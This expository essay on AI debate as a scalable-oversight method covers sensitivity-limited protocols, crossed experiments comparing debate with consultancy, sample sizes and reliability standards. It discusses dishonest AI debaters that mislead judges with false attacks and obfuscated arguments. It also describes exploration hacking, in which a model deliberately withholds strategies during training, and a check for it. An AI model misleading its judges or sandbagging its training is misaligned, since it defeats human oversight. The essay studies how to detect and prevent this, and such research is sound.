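The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* keeps the stability condition and drops the probability estimates. The first debater splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to mistakes. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, favoring those that matter more, and the debate continues with that subclaim until a person can judge it.

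Suppose a debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and that the conclusion holds if a majority do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 claims must be wrong, so checking one at random finds an error about a quarter of the time. If the debater claims only 50 supporting papers, a single mistake could reverse the majority, and a random check might find it only 2% of the time. The opponent can object that such an argument is too sensitive to single errors.

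The sensitivity here is the same ρ as in prover-estimator debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels of subclaims, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of catching a false main claim, so about 190 debates would catch it with 95% probability. Checking the whole tree, with 99 subclaims under every claim, would mean judging 970,299 (99³) simple claims.

This guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to every question and to any strategy the other side uses. The opponent only has to be able to calculate how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, not which of them are true, so it can be much less capable than the first debater. An honest first debater always wins if it can find an argument within the sensitivity limit and answer all the subclaims in it.

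The work required still grows quickly with the depth of the argument, roughly as ρᵈ for d levels. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better on the same argument if its only information about human judgment comes from asking for answers. This is why the protocol is called instance-optimal. The proof also confirms the main limitation, which is that random checks are no better than going through the whole argument if every one of the 100 steps matters. A protocol could avoid this limit only by using knowledge of how people reach their judgments, and the paper offers no method for that.

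When an argument is stable enough, a second debater may not be necessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi object in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of which is truthful. They designed protocols in which a single AI proves its answer to a judge who makes random checks. Suppose an argument rests on 100 human judgments, and its conclusion can be false only if at least ten of them are wrong. If the conclusion is false, 29 random checks have a 95% chance of finding a wrong judgment. The full protocols are more complicated because later questions may depend on earlier answers, and they require an exact description of the whole computation in advance. They too fail when the conclusion depends on every judgment being right.

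### Which protocol has a guarantee?

The original debate protocol's guarantee holds when both debaters can solve every subclaim, however hard. When debaters have limited computing power, the choice of protocol depends on how long and stable the argument is and how similar the debaters are.

| Argument and debaters | Doubly-efficient | Prover-estimator | Instance-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short enough to write out, every step matters | Yes, if human answers don't vary | Only at about the cost of checking everything | Only at about the cost of checking everything |
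| Too long to write out, stable, debaters equally able | No | Yes, on average | Yes |
| Too long to write out, stable, opponent much weaker | No | No | Yes |
| Too long to write out, every step matters | No | No | No |

Changing the debaters can therefore change which protocol has a guarantee. Replacing two different experts with two copies of a model could make the guarantee for prover-estimator debate apply. Giving the debaters more computing power could allow doubly-efficient debate to handle a longer argument.

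A reversal in the ranking of these protocols remains a theoretical possibility, because nobody has yet compared them on the same questions with both human and AI debaters. A protocol with no guarantee may still work well, for example if dishonest debaters rarely manage to construct obfuscated arguments, and one with a guarantee may work badly if training never finds the strategies that the theorem relies on. The theorems also treat human judgment as the standard of truth, and Irving acknowledged in the 2025 discussion that systematic human bias could undermine the result.

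## Experiments that could settle the question

To show that the ranking of two structures reverses when AI debaters replace human ones, an experiment must measure judges' accuracy in all four combinations of structure and debater type. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9% and that consultancy lowered it by 1.3%, but AI systems did all the arguing. The main quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* compared human with AI persuaders across 1,242 participants, but no persuader faced an opponent. Michael and colleagues measured all four combinations in 2023, but ran too few sessions to tell a reversal from chance.

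### A crossed experiment

A crossed experiment tests every combination of debater and structure. In the simplest version, people and an AI system argue about the same questions, in debate and in standard consultancy, before human judges drawn at random from one pool. The main outcome is the interaction, which is the difference between debate's lead with people and its lead with AI:

I = (D_people − C_people) − (D_AI − C_AI),

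where D and C again stand for judge accuracy in debate and consultancy. If debate leads by ten points with people and trails by two with AI, I is 12 points.

The questions need known answers and plausible wrong ones. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that a full proof of the answer should be too long to fit in the debate, since otherwise one debater could write it out. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of prover-estimator debate, Jacob Pfau suggested asking whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when only the debaters can see the proof. A dishonest debater could present another correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Such questions are closer to research advice than questions about short stories are.

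People and AI should have the same word and time limits, and the software should release all speeches on a fixed schedule so that a slow reply doesn't reveal who is lying. Judges should not know who is arguing. Participants in the quiz experiments were told only that their partner might be a person or an AI, and might or might not be helpful. Each debate should last at least two rounds. A quarter of the judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' human debates came when the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

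Even then, the experiment will mostly measure preparation if the researchers train the people for months and give the AI a single prompt, or the reverse. The results could also mislead if judges adapt to one kind of debater faster than to the other. In the quiz experiments, the AI became less persuasive over repeated interactions and the human persuaders did not, so a long series of sessions per judge would make the AI look worse at deceiving judges than it is when they first encounter it.

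### How many judgments it takes

With n independent judgments in each of the four cells, the variance of I is S/n, where S is the sum of p(1 − p) over the four accuracies. The accuracies from 2023 give

S = 0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26 + 0.78 × 0.22 + 0.80 × 0.20 ≈ 0.658.

A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, or 2.8 in total. Setting I equal to 2.8 × √(S/n) and solving for n gives

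n = 2.8² × S/I² = 7.84 × 0.658/0.12² ≈ 360.

A 12-point interaction therefore requires about 360 judgments per cell, or 1,440 in total. Because I is squared, a six-point interaction requires four times as many, about 1,430 per cell. The 2023 experiment had between 76 and 154 sessions per cell, which gave it about a 30% chance of detecting a true difference of 12 points.

The interaction can be significant without a reversal, because the same structure may lead for both humans and AI by different amounts. With 360 judgments per cell, the 95% margin of error is about six points for each lead and eight for the interaction. The table shows how to interpret some hypothetical results.

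| Debate's lead with people | Debate's lead with AI | Interaction | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −9 | 19 | The ranking reverses |
| 18 | 7 | 11 | Debate wins with both, by less with AI |
| 10 | −2 | 12 | The debaters matter, but either structure could be better with AI |
| 8 | 9 | −1 | Debate wins with both |
| 3 | −2 | 5 | Too little evidence to say |

Showing a reversal takes more data than showing an interaction, because both leads must differ clearly from zero. If debate truly led by six points with people and trailed by six with AI, an experiment would need about 960 judgments per cell for an 80% chance of detecting both differences.

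A shrinking lead is also harder to interpret than a reversed one, because easy questions push every accuracy towards 100% and so shrink the differences. A lead of 84% to 74% is about the same advantage in odds as 95% to 91%, although it is ten points rather than four. Measuring in odds instead of percentage points can change the size of a lead, but it can't turn a lead into a deficit.

Carro and colleagues chose a minimum sample of 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, to detect an interaction that statisticians conventionally call medium. In a two-by-two experiment with the accuracies above, a medium interaction would be about 41 points, so an experiment planned by the same convention would almost certainly fail to detect a 12-point interaction.

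The calculation also assumes that judgments are independent. If k judgments share a transcript and their errors have correlation ρ, the effective sample size is the number of judgments divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. Suppose researchers save money by running 36 debates and showing each to ten judges. With ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 360 judgments carry about as much information as 97 independent ones.

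Repeated verdicts from one AI judge add even less information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 among repeated votes by the same model on one test set, which makes eight votes equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.4 independent ones. Combining different models helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

Researchers who add open consultancy to the experiment need to measure something besides accuracy, because a judge who accepts every answer is as accurate as the adviser without overseeing anything. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth.

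If the judge gives the AI's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, the AI's advantage from honesty is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29. The advantage is zero for the judge who accepts every answer. In standard consultancy with yes-or-no verdicts, accuracy already reflects this advantage, as the toy model showed.

### Testing one skill at a time

The crossed experiment could show that a ranking reverses but not why, and the reason matters for predicting what the next model will do. To measure the separate skills from the toy model, researchers could collect true and false cases and show them to different judges in different forms.

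| Skill | What the researchers do | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | Show a false case alone | How often it fools the judge |
| Error-finding | Ask a debater to mark the flaw, with no judge present | How often the mark is right |
| Rebuttal | Show the same false case with a debater's reply | How much less often it fools the judge |
| False attack | Show a true case with a debater's attack | How much more often the judge rejects it |

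Suppose false cases fool 50% of judges when they stand alone and 20% when a reply follows. The replies then prevent 60% of the errors judges would otherwise make. If the debater correctly marked the flaw in 90% of cases, it failed to get about a third of the flaws it found across to the judge. Improving its explanations would then help more than improving its ability to find flaws.

One experiment would have people and AI reply to the same false cases, half written by human liars and half by AI liars. If AI outdoes people by much more at false attacks than at rebuttal, that would support the worry that the ranking of structures reverses for AI. If its advantage at rebuttal is at least as large, the human ranking is more likely to hold. Researchers can also put these measurements into the toy model, predict the accuracy of live debates, and then hold debates to test the prediction. If the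 prediction is far off, that would mean something outside the model matters, such as how the debaters react to each other.

Flaws planted by experimenters could bias the result towards debate, because they may be easier to find than flaws a practised liar would choose. Experimenters would also need to balance the debaters' beliefs and the speaking order across the tests, because both affected persuasiveness in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*.

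Weakening or strengthening debaters in specific ways gives more direct evidence about causes. If consultancy beats debate with AI debaters, researchers could take the debate transcripts, replace the dishonest side's attacks with neutral text of the same length, and show them to new judges. If debate now beats consultancy, false attacks caused the reversal. Researchers could also give human debaters a list of flaws that an AI had found. If the gap between debate and consultancy with human debaters then moves closer to the gap with AI debaters, error-finding explains part of the difference between humans and AI. A ranking that stays the same after every such change would count against the worry that the best structure for humans is wrong for AI, at least for the skills tested.

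The experiment with human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* is a model for this kind of work. The researchers registered their hypotheses publicly before collecting data, gave each participant a single debate, and tested four persuasive tricks separately. Changing only one skill is difficult. For instance, a limit on the length of speeches weakens both false attacks and honest explanations.

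### Raising the debaters' skill

A third kind of experiment raises the debaters' skill in steps and measures whether the accuracy gap between two structures narrows. Khan and colleagues did this with AI debaters and judges in 2024, and the gap widened in debate's favour. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a small test with 100 mathematics problems, in which only the debaters had a calculator. Honesty's advantage in debate grew as the debaters became more persuasive, while consultancy showed no clear trend. A crossed version would also include people at several skill levels, from novices to champions.

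Converging curves would be a warning even if they had not yet crossed, but it is easy to read too much into them. Suppose debate leads by ten points, then seven, then four, at three equally spaced levels of skill. A straight line through those leads puts the crossing a little more than one level past the third. But if each accuracy is estimated from 360 judgments, the trend of −3 points per level has a 95% interval from about −7 to +1, so the lead might not be shrinking at all. A straight line would also miss the flat stretches that Engels and colleagues allow for at low and high levels of ability.

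The hardest test for debate would be to train only the dishonest side. Researchers would hold the judge and the honest debater fixed, train the dishonest debater until its success stops rising, and give a dishonest consultant the same amount of training. If debate still beat consultancy, that would be strong evidence against a reversal. If debate fell behind, researchers would then train the honest debater against the new dishonest one. A quick recovery would suggest that debate needs balanced training, and no recovery would suggest that the dishonest debater had found something that honest debaters can't answer.

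A liar that fails to improve may not have tried the strategies that work. A model could also avoid them on purpose so that training doesn't reinforce them, a behavior researchers call exploration hacking. In its 2025 sketch of a safety argument based on debate, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests checking for this by holding one debater fixed and training its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward hardly drops, it was probably not holding back.

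Researchers could also predict the ranking for a new model before testing it. Elasky and colleagues propose checking two conditions before deployment: that the critic outperforms the judge, and that the judge verifies the critic's claims. Their five pairs of models suggested this rule, so those pairs can't also confirm it. Random guessing would predict five new rankings correctly about 3% of the time. But if debate wins all five, the rule "debate always wins" does just as well, so a fair test needs models for which the two rules give different predictions. Repeated success would make reversals less worrying, even if they do happen, because designers could predict them.

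### How reliable is reliable enough?

All these designs compare one structure with another. In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, Beth Barnes argued that experiments should instead test whether well-informed, well-trained judges who engage deeply reach the right answer with very high reliability. She argued that testing for a significant gain over a baseline requires so many sessions that each one has to be cheap and shallow. Irving agreed, and added that "a high standard for efficacy" had distinguished Barnes's own experiments from some later ones.

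The numbers above support the complaint about cost. At one hour per person per session, 1,440 sessions would take 1,440 hours of judging and 1,080 hours of human debating. Researchers on a budget would be tempted to cut the sessions to ten minutes, which may be too short to reach the long, obfuscated arguments that worry Barnes most.

A comparison is also weak evidence that a structure is safe to use. UK AISI's argument requires an upper limit on how often the system makes mistakes, and a setting in which that many mistakes can't do unacceptable harm. Showing that a structure beats consultancy by ten points establishes neither. Engels and colleagues point to the limits that US rules set in other fields, which are fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours for aircraft and less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation for nuclear reactors.

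Small experiments can't show very high reliability. The two best judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment got all 36 of their human debates right. They were picked out afterwards for that success, but even if they had been chosen in advance, 36 correct verdicts in a row would be compatible with an error rate of 8%. Ruling out an error rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 correct verdicts in a row, and ruling out one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

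The answer key must be at least as reliable as the judges. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5% on their questions, because some official answers were arguable or wrong. An experiment using those questions therefore could not show 99% reliability.

Letting judges abstain when unsure has limited value. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts that people gave with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained.

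Repeating the debate may help more. UK AISI suggests accepting an AI's research paper only if it passes several debates in a row. If each debate reaches the right verdict 84% of the time, a false paper would pass three independent debates 0.4% of the time, and a true one 59% of the time. But if the judge has the same blind spot in every debate, the false paper could pass up to 16% of the time.

Barnes's standard is the right one for deciding whether to rely on a structure at all. It can't replace the crossed experiment, because two structures may both fall short of the standard, and designers would still have to decide which to improve. Deep sessions with expert judges are also good for finding failures. A few dozen sessions are enough to reveal a structure's drop from near-perfect accuracy with people to 50% with AI.

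### Evidence about systems that do not exist yet

Experiments can only test current AI systems, which may not share the capability profile of future ones. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that these experiments also rely on current models to play a dishonest role when told to. A model that had become dishonest through training might behave differently.

Irving and Askell mainly feared that a scheme would pass an experiment and fail later, which fits their view that a failure is easier to believe than a success. How far that view holds depends on why the structure failed. If the debater overlooked evidence, a better debater might fix the failure. But in 38% of the human debates with a wrong verdict, Michael and colleagues judged that the honest debater had made a clear argument and the judge had missed it. That kind of failure is more likely to persist, because a stronger debater would face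 the same inattentive judge.

If the ranking reverses and consultancy beats debate with today's AI because false attacks mislead the judges, that is a good reason to distrust debate with a stronger attacker. The result is much weaker evidence that consultancy can be trusted, since a stronger liar might defeat it too.

Researchers can partly make up for the lack of future systems by building unusual debaters from current models. Handicaps and one-sided training can produce a model that attacks very well but rebuts poorly, or the reverse. Future systems may have skill profiles that these tests don't cover, but any failure in the tests would still reveal a weakness in the debate structure.

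### Choosing a structure in the meantime

Designers who can't wait for these experiments could list the plausible profiles, estimate each structure's accuracy under each profile, and choose the structure with the highest worst-case accuracy. The table applies this rule to invented figures for three structures with assigned answers.

| The AI's profile | Debate, long speeches | Debate, short speeches | Consultancy |
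|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to human debaters | 88% | 83% | 75% |
| Better at rebuttal | 94% | 86% | 68% |
| Better at false attacks | 60% | 71% | 68% |
| Lowest accuracy | 60% | 71% | 68% |

Experiments with people would favour long speeches, which also have the highest average accuracy across the three profiles. The worst-case rule favours short speeches. Their accuracy is five to eight points lower than that of long speeches under the first two profiles, but 11 points higher under the third, in which the AI is good at false attacks. If the first two profiles are equally likely, short speeches have the higher expected accuracy only when the chance of the third is above 37%. It still makes sense to prefer them at a lower chance if the probabilities are little more than guesses and a badly misled judge would do serious harm.

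The rule's choice depends on which profiles are included. Suppose researchers add a fourth profile, an AI that makes subtle mistakes that take a long explanation to expose, with accuracies of 80%, 58% and 62%. The lowest accuracies become 60%, 58% and 62%, so the rule picks consultancy by two points, even though consultancy trails long debate by 13 to 26 points under three of the four profiles. With 360 judgments behind each figure, the margin of error is about five points, so a two-point difference should not determine the choice.

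When the worst cases are this close, designers can compare each structure's largest shortfall from the best structure for the same profile. That shortfall is 11 points for long speeches, 22 for short speeches and 26 for consultancy, which again favours long speeches. Designers should fix the list of profiles before seeing the accuracies and base it on measured skills, so that nobody can keep adding profiles until their preferred structure wins. The list should include strong false attacks even if the current model is poor at them, because training rewards any tactic that wins.

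The structure needs retesting with each new model and after any further training of an old one. The skill tests come first because they need few resources and show which profile the model is closest to. The designers can then compare the current structure with the runner-up, using the new model as the debater. About 260 independent judgments under each structure would give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference. For the comparison to be useful, the designers have to keep the runner-up ready for use, along with its trained judges and software.
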